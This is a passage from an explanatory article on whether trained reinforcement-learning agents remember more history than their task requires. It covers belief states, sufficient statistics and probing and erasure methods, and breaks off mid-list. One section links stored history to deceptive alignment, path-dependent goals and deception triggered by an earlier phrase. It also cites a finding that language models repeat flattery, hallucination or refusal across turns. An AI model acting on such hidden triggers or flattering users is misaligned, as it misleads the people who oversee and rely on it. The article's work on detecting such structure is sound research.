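# Do trained agents internally represent more history than their task requires?

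## What counts as more history than the task requires?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward is multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Many training methods also have the agent estimate a value function, which is the total discounted reward it can expect from a situation if it acts well from then on. A value function that gives a separate figure for each available action is called a Q-function.

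Noughts and crosses is fully observable because the board shows everything relevant to the next move, so remembering earlier moves doesn't help. Chess is almost fully observable, but the right to castle depends on whether the king has moved, which the board does not show. A robot's task is even less observable if it must fetch a cup from a cupboard it looked into ten minutes ago. Chess and the robot's task are partially observable, which means that the current observation leaves out something relevant and memory helps.

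An agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. It grows with every step, and most of it is usually unnecessary for the task. For example, a chess player needs to know whether the king has moved, but not on which turn. The task state is the smallest summary of the history that still allows the best possible performance. Excess history is any information about the past that an agent's internal state contains beyond the task state.

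How an agent retains history depends on its architecture. A recurrent neural network has a hidden state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. At each step, the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest action and observation, then uses it to compute its action or value estimates. Any information left out of the new hidden state is permanently lost. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can look back over its whole context at every step, so it doesn't have to compress the past into a running summary. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this difference as a condition that recurrent networks satisfy and transformers do not, namely that the new summary follows from the old summary and the latest step.

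Language-model agents are an extreme case, since they commonly append every observation and action to a growing text and reread it before each move. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) replaced that text with short records kept by small programs. This cut the average input to the model by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in ScienceWorld, both text-based game environments, with no systematic change in success detected. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary. But this result is about the model's input, and a model can have a sentence in its context without using it. How much history the model represents internally, in its activations (the numbers the network computes while it runs), is a separate question.

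### The belief state

Theory has an exact answer to what an agent in a partially observable task should remember, provided someone knows how the environment works. Suppose the environment is always in one of a known list of states that the agent cannot see. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and O(o′ | s′) the probability that state s′ produces observation o′. The belief state b gives the probability of each state in light of the history. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, set out the standard update in two steps. The prediction step pushes the old belief through the dynamics:

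b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The correction step then weights each state by how well it accounts for the new observation, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) · b̄(s′) / Σₓ O(o′ | x) · b̄(x), where x runs over all states

Both steps are necessary, and their order matters. Chattopadhayay and Halder accidentally left the prediction step out of an earlier version of their algorithm. Without that step, the belief is wrong whenever the state can change between observations.

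For example, a treasure is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and a sensor indicates the correct door 80% of the time. The treasure doesn't move, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. One reading of "left" raises the belief in the left door from 0.5 to 0.8, a second raises it to about 0.94, and a reading of "right" after that brings it back to exactly 0.8. An agent that has seen left, left, right is therefore in the same position as one that has seen a single left, and the difference between their histories has no bearing on which door to open.

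In general, the Q-function depends on the history only through the belief, as Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) explain in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. An agent that tracked the belief and forgot everything else could therefore still act optimally.

### Three flips of a coin

A statistic is any function of the data. *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* (Shalizi and Shalizi, 2004) defines a statistic as sufficient for predicting a sequence if it carries as much information about the future as the entire past does. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be calculated from any other sufficient statistic, which makes it the most compressed one. The full history is always a sufficient statistic, but it is hardly ever minimal.

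*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. The task is to predict the probability that the next flip lands heads. After n flips, k of them heads, the best answer is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads therefore both give 3/5. A perfect predictor needs to track only n and k, so remembering the order of the flips is more than the task requires.

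The excess in this example can be calculated exactly. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. After three flips the number of heads is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and with a uniformly drawn bias all four are equally likely, so the count carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Half the time the count is 1 or 2, and the flip that differs from the other two is equally likely to be in any of three positions. Knowing the order therefore adds ½ · log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits, for a total of 2.79. So up to 0.79 bits of what a network holds about these flips can be excess. The proportion of excess can be higher for longer sequences. After ten flips the count carries 3.46 bits and the order adds another 4.99, so more than half of what a network with perfect recall holds would be excess.

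The training objective does not require a network to discard the order of the sequence. The loss scores only predictions, so two networks that predict alike get the same score even if one of them could also reproduce the sequence. Ortega and colleagues state that the objective does not enforce a minimal memory, that learned memories often are not minimal in practice, and that training runs that start from different random settings can end up with different memories. Other pressures, such as limited capacity, might still remove the order, but that is an empirical question.

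The same kind of record works for simple decisions. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that, for slot machines that each pay out with a fixed unknown probability, it is enough to remember the number of wins and losses on each machine.

### Required for what?

The memory's purpose was obvious in the coin example, but in most tasks a memory could serve several purposes, and how much history is enough depends on which one we choose. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) defines sufficiency relative to a chosen function of the history. A summary is sufficient for that function if we can compute the function from the summary alone.

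The T-maze shows how much the answers can differ. The agent starts at the foot of a long corridor, where it sees a cue indicating whether to turn up or down at the junction at the far end to reach a treasure. In the version that Lambrechts and colleagues use, the reward is 4 for reaching the treasure, −0.1 for walking into a wall or taking the wrong turn, and 0 for every other move, with a discount factor of 0.98. According to the formal definition in their appendix, the agent observes "Up" or "Down" on the starting square, "Corridor" on every square along the way, and "Junction" at the end, so it never observes how far along the corridor it is.

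To act perfectly, the agent needs to remember only one bit. It walks right until it sees "Junction", then turns in the direction the cue indicated.

An agent needs more history to know the value of its situation. In a corridor of length 50, an agent on square c that plays optimally will collect the treasure after 50 − c further moves and a final turn, so the value is 4 · 0.98^(50−c). This value rises from about 1.46 on the starting square to 4 at the junction. Every corridor square looks the same, so the agent must keep track of its position to get the value right.

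The full belief consists of the cue and the position. With 2 cues and 51 squares, there are 102 possibilities. An agent that walks straight to the treasure spends equal time in each on average, so the belief carries log₂(102) = 6.67 bits. Predicting observations requires the same amount of information, because the agent must know its position to predict when "Junction" will appear and the cue to predict what it would see if it returned to the starting square.

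A figure for excess history means little unless the standard for what is required is stated with it. If the standard is performance, the 5.67 bits of position are excess, because the task state is the cue plus whatever the agent sees at the moment. But many agents learn by estimating the Q-function, which, as Lambrechts and colleagues remark, generally needs a richer summary of the history than the optimal policy does. Finding the position in such an agent's memory would hardly be surprising, since its training required it.

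A summary that serves as a memory has to suffice for the present and also contain the information needed to compute the next summary. Halfway down the corridor, the best action is to walk right and the values are the same whichever cue the agent saw, so the cue is irrelevant at that moment. However, an agent that drops the cue there will not know which way to turn at the junction.

Ni and colleagues rank three kinds of summary by strictness. The strictest, the belief, must predict rewards and the next observation. The second must predict the expected reward and its own next value. The least strict must only give the right Q-values. A summary that meets one standard also meets the less strict ones, but may not meet the stricter ones. Chittepu and colleagues cite an even weaker standard from older work, under which a summary need only preserve the action that a policy selects.

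Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, states that a summary can be good enough for prediction but not for control. This is consistent with the ordering from Ni and colleagues, whose top level requires predicting rewards as well as observations. Kim means predicting observations alone, and a summary that is good enough for that may lose a distinction that affects only the reward.

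In the plain T-maze, the upper standards coincide because the time left until the agent reaches the treasure reveals its position. Lambrechts and colleagues separated the standards by adding randomly drifting variables that the agent observes through noise but that affect nothing else. The agent must track these variables to predict all its observations, but not to reach the treasure or even to predict its exact value.

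Some history is excess by every standard. Suppose one agent walks straight to square 20, while another bumps into the wall twice and backtracks before reaching square 20 under the same cue. If the task has no deadline, both agents now have the same belief, the same values and the same best action, so any trace of the detour in the second agent's internal state is excess.

### Causal states and bisimulation

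For pure prediction, the minimal summary of the past is the causal state of the process. Two pasts belong to the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that no summary with fewer distinctions predicts as well, and that this one is unique up to relabelling. The current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, so the summary can be updated step by step, as a recurrent network would have to do.

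Shalizi and Shalizi give the example of the "even process", which emits a string of As and Bs. In its first state, it emits an A and stays, or emits a B and moves to the second state, with equal probability. In the second state, it always emits a B and returns to the first. There is therefore always an even number of Bs between any two As. To predict the next symbol, a predictor needs to know only whether the current run of Bs is odd or even. But the run can be any length, so no fixed window of recent symbols is always enough. Memory that reaches far back is therefore not necessarily excessive. A predictor may need the one bit it keeps from a thousand steps back, while keeping just the last three symbols in full may be more than the task requires.

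A belief can also retain more history than the causal states do, because it is a distribution over whatever states the modeller chose to list. Suppose a lamp shines red or blue on the first step and then burns out permanently. If the modeller includes the lamp's color in the state, the belief will retain the color until the end of the episode. The causal states drop it immediately because nothing in the future depends on it.

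Bisimulation is the counterpart when only rewards matter. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines it on histories. A grouping of histories is a bisimulation if, for every possible next action, any two histories in the same group have the same distribution of immediate rewards and the same probability of leading into each group. The definition refers to itself, but one can check any proposed grouping against it. In the T-maze, grouping histories by cue and position passes this check, and that grouping leaves out the detour at square 20. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to model traffic lights but not the leaves on the trees.

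A grouping that puts every history in its own group is trivially a bisimulation too. Only the coarsest bisimulation is minimal, so showing that an agent's memory respects some bisimulation does not show that the agent has discarded anything. Freed and colleagues had this problem with their own training method. Its objective rewards a summary for being sufficient but does not penalize surplus information, so they had to add a separate limit on how much the summary could hold.

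### What perfect performance leaves open

An agent can play perfectly and still let excess history affect its actions, because two actions may be equally good. Suppose a robot crosses a hall with a pillar in the middle and two equally short ways around it. If it passes on the left when it came in by the north door and on the right otherwise, it loses no reward, although its choice depends on something that no longer matters. Chattopadhayay and Halder are therefore wrong when they write that any policy which attains the optimal value must be a function of the belief. Elsewhere in the same paper, they correctly state that *some* optimal policy depends on the belief alone. Mikulik and colleagues could not compare agents action by action because their slot-machine tasks have several optimal policies, so they compared rewards instead.

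We therefore cannot use reward to rule out that history influences behavior. When actions are tied in value, history can influence which one the agent chooses without lowering reward. Chattopadhayay and Halder expect this to happen normally in language-model agents. Two histories that justify the same belief will usually differ as text, and the model conditions on the text.

### Two meanings of path dependence

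"Path dependence" has two easily confused meanings in this area. The Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* uses it to mean that a model's behavior is sensitive to the details of its training. If training is path-dependent, training the same network with a different random seed, or having it learn features in a different order, may produce a model that generalizes differently. This matters to arguments about deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well during training while pursuing some other aim, because it affects whether early checks and corrections still hold for the final model.

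In the sense that concerns excess history, the path is the one a trained agent, with fixed weights, takes within a single episode. The question is whether the agent behaves differently after reaching the same task state by two different routes. Even if training produced the same agent every time, that agent might still behave differently after entering by the north door than after entering by the south door.

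A robot's habits around a pillar matter because the same structure could support a more harmful goal or behavior. An agent might have a path-dependent goal, so that its preferences in the same task state depend on how it got there. Tests that reach the state by the usual route would miss this. An agent might also practise conditional deception, behaving well in general while concealing a different behavior that appears once some condition is met, such as having read a certain phrase much earlier.

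*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports a milder form of carry-over, in which a language model that has hallucinated, flattered the user or refused a request tends to do so again in later turns. The paper classifies each turn as having the behavior or lacking it, then adds the probability that a turn with the behavior is followed by another with it to the probability that a turn without it is followed by another without it. The sum would be 1 if the previous turn made no difference, and it is higher when the model tends to repeat itself. Some of that persistence may be legitimate, since a user who asks for something dangerous twice should be refused twice, so the sum alone does not separate excess history from relevant history.

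An agent needs excess history to have a path-dependent goal. If its internal state held only the task state, it could not distinguish between different routes to that state, so it could not prefer different things after them. Deception triggered by an earlier event that is irrelevant to the task also needs excess history, but deception triggered by something currently visible, such as a date in the current prompt, needs no memory. Excess history does not imply a path-dependent goal or deception, since a network may store the order of three coin flips and never act on it.

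## How can excess history be measured?

Let H be an agent's history, M its internal state and Z the task state. Excess history is the conditional mutual information between the history and the internal state, given the task state:

I(H; M | Z)

Mutual information, in the standard definition that *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) uses, is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. Conditioning on Z means that we already know the task state and ask how much more the internal state reveals about the past. Since the history determines the task state, we can also write the excess as a subtraction:

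I(H; M | Z) = I(H; M) − I(Z; M)

For the three coin flips, the excess is 0.79 bits in a network with perfect recall and 0 in one that keeps only the number of heads.

### Why the exact figure misleads

For most real networks, this formula gives its maximum value. An internal state is a list of real numbers, which the network usually computes without noise, so two different histories will almost always produce lists that differ somewhere, if only in the sixth decimal place. Mutual information doesn't depend on the size of that difference. A network in which a detour has left a barely detectable trace therefore gets the same score as one that uses a third of its neurons to represent the detour.

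*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) states a theorem about noiseless networks with common activation functions. If the input is continuous, such as a reading from a distance sensor, the mutual information between the input and any layer is infinite. If the input is discrete, the mutual information is the same for almost all settings of the network's weights. In either case, training could not change the mutual information, so measuring it cannot distinguish a network that retains little history from one that retains a lot.

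Transformers have the same property. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard transformer language model gives every prompt a different activation vector at the last token, with probability 1. The proof assumes random initial weights and smooth activation functions, and the result holds after any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, counting two vectors as identical if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no identical pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

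Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered the text from the activations. Their algorithm works through the prompt one position at a time, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded activation. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the activations at every position. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

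Taken literally, the formula therefore implies that every such transformer represents more history than its task requires, unless the task requires all of it. This is correct, but it doesn't help in comparing agents.

Researchers can get a finite and variable estimate of mutual information by rounding the activations or adding noise to them, but the result depends on how coarsely they round or how much noise they add. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) argues that published estimates for noiseless networks often reflect the geometry of the activations and the choice of estimator.

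*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a measure called V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of probes, such as all linear probes, can extract. The paper points out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, because mutual information places no limit on the computation used to extract an answer. If the family includes every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

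Limiting the probe narrows the question, but networks can still differ on it. One reason to start with linear probes is that the next layer of a network typically begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so the network itself could easily extract any information that a linear probe can read.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues developed conditional probing to find out what a language model's activations add to something simpler, such as the identity of a word. The method carries over to agents if the task state serves as the baseline. It has four steps:

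1. Choose a fact Y about the past, such as the route the agent took or the number of times it hit a wall.
2. Run many episodes and record Y, the task state Z and the internal state M.
3. Train one probe to predict Y from Z alone, and another to predict Y from Z and M together.
4. Compare the probes on new episodes.

If L is a probe's average prediction loss in bits, the result is

gain = L(Z) − L(Z, M)

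If Y is already part of the task state, like the cue in the T-maze, the first probe predicts it perfectly and the gain is 0. If Y is a detour that no longer matters, the task state helps little in predicting it, so any gain must come from the internal state.

An older method trains one probe on the activations alone and another on the baseline alone, then subtracts the second probe's score from the first's. This lowers the result when the activations lack information that the baseline already provides. In the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, the older method measured 0.16 bits of information about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself provides. Conditional probing measured 0.20 bits.

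The gain can also be too high. Suppose Y is whether two switches are in the same position, and the task state lists both positions. The task state then determines Y, but a linear probe cannot compute Y from the two positions. If the network has already computed it, the probe with access to M will do better, and the gain will look like excess history. When there are few task states, this can be fixed by giving the probe a separate input for each one. Even a linear probe can then learn any rule that depends on the task state, and with enough data the gain becomes a lower bound on I(H; M | Z).

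A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by assigning each word a random part of speech and training probes to predict the random labels. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. A linear probe on ELMo got 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high score on the real task is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

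*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks isolate the probe's contribution. One of its probes scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper challenges the assumption that activations cannot carry the information needed for a random task. Activations that distinguish every history carry enough information for any labelling of those histories, including a random one. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust the probe's score, but it does not show that the network has discarded any history.

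### Two routes to one junction

Suppose a maze has a north route and a south route that meet at a junction. The agent takes each route half the time, the junction looks the same from both, and nothing later in the task depends on which route it took. A probe predicts the route from the agent's internal state at the junction with 90% accuracy.

Without the probe, our uncertainty about the route is 1 bit. Once we have the probe's prediction, all that remains uncertain is whether the prediction is wrong, which happens 10% of the time. That uncertainty is at most

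h(0.1) = −0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

The prediction therefore carries at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the route. The probe computed its prediction from the internal state, and processing cannot add information about the route, so the internal state also carries at least 0.53 bits. All of this is excess, because the route is part of the history but not of the task state.

The minimum number of bits implied by a probe's accuracy does not rise linearly with that accuracy. An accuracy of 60% implies at least 0.03 bits, 75% at least 0.19, and 99% at least 0.92. The calculation requires the probe's true accuracy, which a test only estimates. If the 90% comes from 100 test episodes, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 83%, which guarantees only about a third of a bit. The calculation also assumes that the routes are equally likely. If the agent took the north route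 90% of the time, a probe that always answered "north" would be 90% accurate without using any information from the agent's internal state.

The 0.53 bits are a minimum, because the network may store the route perfectly in a form that this probe cannot read, and may also store other facts about the past. The result does not show that the trace lasts, since it could be gone ten steps after the junction. It also does not show that the agent's behavior depends on the route, let alone that its goals do.

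Researchers need to rule out simpler explanations before attributing the 90% to a memory of the route. One is that the probe recognizes individual episodes. Neighboring steps in an episode have very similar activations, so a probe trained on step 40 may succeed on step 41 for that reason alone. The test should therefore use whole trajectories left out of the probe's training. The trajectories should also vary within each route, for example in their starting squares and pauses. If every trip along a route were identical, there would be only two activation vectors at the junction, and a probe could separate them however small the difference.

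Another explanation is elapsed time. If the north route takes 12 steps and the south route 15, researchers can decode the route from a network that only counts steps. The count may be excess history if the task has no deadline, but it is not a memory of where the agent went. Researchers can make the routes equally long or add the step number to the baseline.

They can also borrow a control from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), in which probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control was to shuffle the real labels among states at the same position and train new probes on them. The original probes scored higher than these by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for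 another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the maze, the equivalent is to shuffle the route labels among episodes that reach the junction at the same step. A probe that reads only elapsed time will do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

The current observation can also reveal the route. Two views that look identical to a person may differ by a few pixels. Many agents also receive their previous action as an input, including the slot-machine players in Mikulik and colleagues' study, and an agent that has just moved south must have come from the north. To check for such clues, researchers can train a probe on the agent's current input alone, which should score 50%. If it scores higher, they can add a stretch of shared corridor before the junction so that the latest inputs are the same on both routes.

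Finally, we should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Untrained recurrent networks often retain past inputs through their dynamics alone, which is known as the reservoir effect. If the probe also reaches 90% accuracy on the untrained copy, the route is still in the trained agent's memory, but we have no evidence that training put it there.

### Simulation in both directions

A probe tests one fact about the past at a time, and researchers may not think of the right one. Mikulik and colleagues instead compared a network's whole memory with that of an optimal agent. They treated both as state machines, which have one rule that turns the current state and the next input into a new state, and another that produces an output. Machine A simulates machine B if B's states can be mapped to A's states so that every run of B becomes a valid run of A with the same outputs.

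The coin example shows why the direction of simulation matters. Suppose a network has different internal states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. The optimal predictor has one state for both, "three flips, two heads". The optimal predictor can simulate the network because we can map both network states to that one state. But the network cannot simulate the optimal predictor, because a map can send that state to only one of the two network states. Excess history therefore appears as a failure to map the optimal predictor's states to the network's.

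Real networks never match exactly, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how close each simulation comes. They gave both agents the same inputs and trained a small neural network to map one agent's states to the other's, using 500 episodes for training and 500 for testing. State dissimilarity is the mean squared error between the mapped states and the receiving agent's actual states. Output dissimilarity is the difference between the original agent's output and the output the receiving agent produces from the mapped state. They measured both in each direction, which gives four numbers.

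Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, used the same four measures but chose the test episodes differently. Mikulik and colleagues let the trained network play the slot machines and fed its experiences to both agents. Kuo and colleagues let the optimal agent generate the episodes, which they consider a stricter test. The choice matters because a simulation could be accurate in situations that one agent often reaches but poor in situations that the agent avoids.

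Low state dissimilarity from the network to the optimal agent means that the task state can be recovered from the network's memory. Kuo and colleagues point out that this alone is weak evidence that the two memories are alike, because a flexible map can also extract the task state from the verbose record in an untrained network. Mapping from the optimal agent to the network tests for excess history. A map that minimizes squared error sends each task state to the average of the network states that occur with it. If the map is well fitted, the remaining error therefore measures how much the network's states vary across histories that share a task state.

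Averaging several network states may produce a state that the network never enters on its own. The output from that state can be wrong even if the network's output is right after every real history. High output dissimilarity from the optimal agent to the network is therefore a sign that their memories have different structures, and it can occur even when the network performs perfectly.

Simulation requires an optimal agent for comparison, which limits it to tasks that researchers can solve exactly. It also measures squared error, not bits, so a faint trace of history counts for less than a strong one with the same information. Mikulik and colleagues made their test even less sensitive to faint traces by first reducing each network's state to between two and four principal components, the directions in which it varies most. These captured 88% to 97% of the variance in the trained networks,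 and state dissimilarity could not detect any history stored in the rest.

### Comparing histories that end in the same task state

Researchers can also look at the scatter directly by collecting different histories that lead to the same task state, running the agent through each, and comparing the resulting activations. They don't need a map, and they don't have to decide in advance which fact about the past to look for.

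The histories being compared must match in length and latest observation as well as task state. In the example of the treasure behind one of two doors, the readings left-left-right justify the same belief as a single left, but they take longer. Left-right-left justifies the same belief as left-left-right and takes equally long, but it ends in a different reading, and the latest reading affects the activations directly. Left-right-left and right-left-left are a fair pair because they match in all three ways. So do the coin sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, which Mikulik and colleagues give as an example of what a network might fail to merge. Longer sequences provide many more histories with the same task state, such as the 184,756 ways to get 10 heads in 20 flips.

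Different histories almost never produce identical activations, so some distance between the activations is expected even when two histories lead to the same task state. Researchers need to compare that distance with a baseline, such as the typical distance between activations for histories that lead to different task states. If the first distance is a hundredth of the second, the network has almost merged the histories that share a task state. If the two distances are similar, the task state accounts for little of the variation in activations.

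A small distance between activations can affect behavior if later computation amplifies it, while a large one may have no effect. Comparing the network's outputs for the same pairs of histories, including its predictions or actions several steps later, can show whether the distance matters. In tasks with continuous beliefs, two histories rarely lead to exactly the same belief. If the correct belief is 0.80 after one history and 0.81 after another, part of the distance between their activations reflects that difference in task state.

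### Does the network use what it stores?

The main objection to probing is that a network need not use the information a probe can read from it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found clear examples in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing this information from BERT's final layer changed its accuracy at predicting words from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six linguistic properties, the study found no significant correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much erasing it harmed BERT's predictions.

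Their method, amnesic probing, begins by training a linear probe to find a direction w in activation space that indicates the property. It then removes that direction from each activation vector m:

m̃ = m − (m · w / ‖w‖²) w

Other directions may encode the same property, so the procedure trains a new probe on the remaining activations, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. The network then finishes its computation with the edited activations.

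Erasing a property can also damage a model in unrelated ways, so Elazar and colleagues compared it with removing the same number of random directions. Erasing detailed parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing random directions cut it only to 56%. This is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The evidence is much weaker for grammatical relations between words, where erasure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing random directions lowered it to 12%.

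In another check, the researchers gave the erased property back to the model and retrained its last step. Performance should recover if the erasure removed only that property. For grammatical relations, it recovered to just 74%, so the erasure had removed other useful information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two erasure methods that should remove the target property more precisely.

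To apply this to the maze, researchers would erase the route from the agent's internal state at the junction and let the episode continue. They should compare action probabilities and value estimates, as well as reward, before and after the erasure, because behavior can change without any loss of reward, as with the robot and the pillar.

Swapping provides more specific evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a version that uses a probe to find the part of the activations that carries a property, then replaces only that part with its counterpart from another run. In the maze, researchers would take the route component from a north-route episode and insert it at the junction in a south-route episode. The task state is the same in both, so an agent that ignores the route should carry on as before. If it instead acts as it normally does after the north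 route, the stored route influences its behavior.

The swap should replace only part of the state. In a recurrent network, the hidden state and the inputs determine everything that follows, so replacing the whole hidden state would reproduce the north-route episode from that point on. This would show whether the two episodes differ, but not which part of the memory is responsible. In a transformer, a swap at one position may have no effect because later layers can still retrieve the route from earlier positions.

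Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after erasing information does not prove that the network ignored it, since the network may have a second copy or another way to compute the same result. A change in performance can also mislead if the edit alters several features at once or puts the network into a state it would never otherwise reach.

The result also depends on the situation. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing information about where phrases begin lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did. There had been no sign that BERT used this information when the word was visible. Likewise, a route that has no influence at the junction might affect behavior later in the episode, or under a condition that the researchers never tried.

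Each method therefore suits a different question:

| Question | Method | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the internal state contain a particular fact about the past that the task state lacks? | Conditional probing | Bits that the chosen kind of probe can read |
| Is the memory as a whole equivalent to an optimal agent's? | Simulation in both directions | Errors in states and outputs, in each direction |
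| Does the network keep apart histories that the task treats as the same? | Matched-state comparison | Distances between activations, relative to a yardstick |
| Does the stored history affect behavior? | Erasing or swapping | Changes in actions, values or reward |

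## Do recurrent agents learn the belief state and nothing more?

Mikulik and colleagues ran the simulation test in both directions on fourteen tasks and found that their trained networks represented everything the optimal agents represented, and probably more.

They trained the networks by memory-based meta-learning. Each training episode draws a new task from a fixed family, such as coins with different biases. The network's weights stay the same throughout the episode, so it can adapt to the current task only through its memory. All the networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks with learned gates that control what enters the memory and what stays there.

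In ten of the tasks, the network predicted the next coin flip, roll of a three-sided die, or draw from an exponential or normal distribution with an unknown parameter. In the other four, it chose between two slot machines. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks per task. They compared each network with a Bayes-optimal agent, which updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule and makes the best prediction or choice given those beliefs.

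### Sufficient, but probably not minimal

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. Mikulik and colleagues measured the gap in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two forecasts are identical and grows as they move apart. For a coin whose bias was equally likely to be any value, the total divergence over an episode was 3.178 for untrained networks and 0.006 for trained ones. Trained networks had a divergence of at most 0.066 on every prediction task. On the slot machines, their reward differed from the optimal agents' by at most 0.010. The networks also handled 30-step episodes, although they had trained on episodes of only 20 steps.

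Their memories matched less well. The table gives medians over the ten training runs for six of the tasks. The last two columns show how much the output changes when one agent's state is translated into the other's.

| Task | Difference in behavior | Output error, network to optimal | Output error, optimal to network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, any bias equally likely | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 0.030 |
| Coin, usually biased toward tails | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.156 |
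| Three-sided die | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Normal distribution, low noise | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.746 |
| Slot machines that pay or don't | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| Slot machines with normally distributed payouts | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.430 |

The first four rows are divergences and the last two are differences in reward, so the numbers are comparable only within a row or between rows of the same kind.

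The network's memory can be translated into the optimal agent's counts or averages, and the optimal agent then gives nearly the same output as the network did. The memory is therefore a sufficient statistic, or very close to one. Translating the other way is much less accurate, with an error about 47 times as large for the first coin. For the slot machines with normally distributed payouts, a trained network running on translated states loses 0.430 in reward, about as much as an untrained network (0.415).

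Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks represent differently some histories that the optimal agent treats as the same, such as the same coin flips in a different order. This does not surprise them, because nothing in training explicitly rewards a minimal memory. The networks also had room to spare, with 64 numbers for the prediction tasks and 512 for the slot machines, while the optimal agents needed only two to four. In principle, layers three units wide would have been enough for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks took longer to train and converged less smoothly. Training penalties that restrain a network (regularization) could force its memory to be smaller, but Mikulik and colleagues note that overly strong ones could leave it unable to represent all the states that the optimal solution requires.

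The failed translation has another possible explanation. The map fills in only the two to four principal components it was trained on, and the researchers set all the other components of the network's state to their averages before computing the output. In the prediction tasks, the error in the mapped components was between 0.003 and 0.040. The researchers had rescaled these components to have a variance of 1, so the optimal agent's state accounts for roughly 96% or more of their variation, and they can hold little excess history. The failure must come from the small remainder or from the components replaced with averages, which hold 3% to 12% of the variance.

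Those components may well contain the order of the flips, but they may also contain the count in a form that two components cannot capture. Suppose a network has exactly one state for each count and arranges these states along a curved surface. It stores no excess history, but flattening the surface would still change the output. A simple control would be to replace the same components of the network's own states with averages and see whether the output also goes wrong. If it does, the failed translation is weak evidence of excess history. Mikulik and colleagues therefore have strong evidence that the memories are sufficient and weaker evidence that they are not minimal.

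### Six kinds of task

Kuo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks. They describe no reduction to principal components, so history stored anywhere in a layer can raise their state error. Their tasks fall into six classes:

- **Fixed slot machines.** The agent chooses between two machines for 40 steps. Each machine has an unknown but constant chance of paying out.
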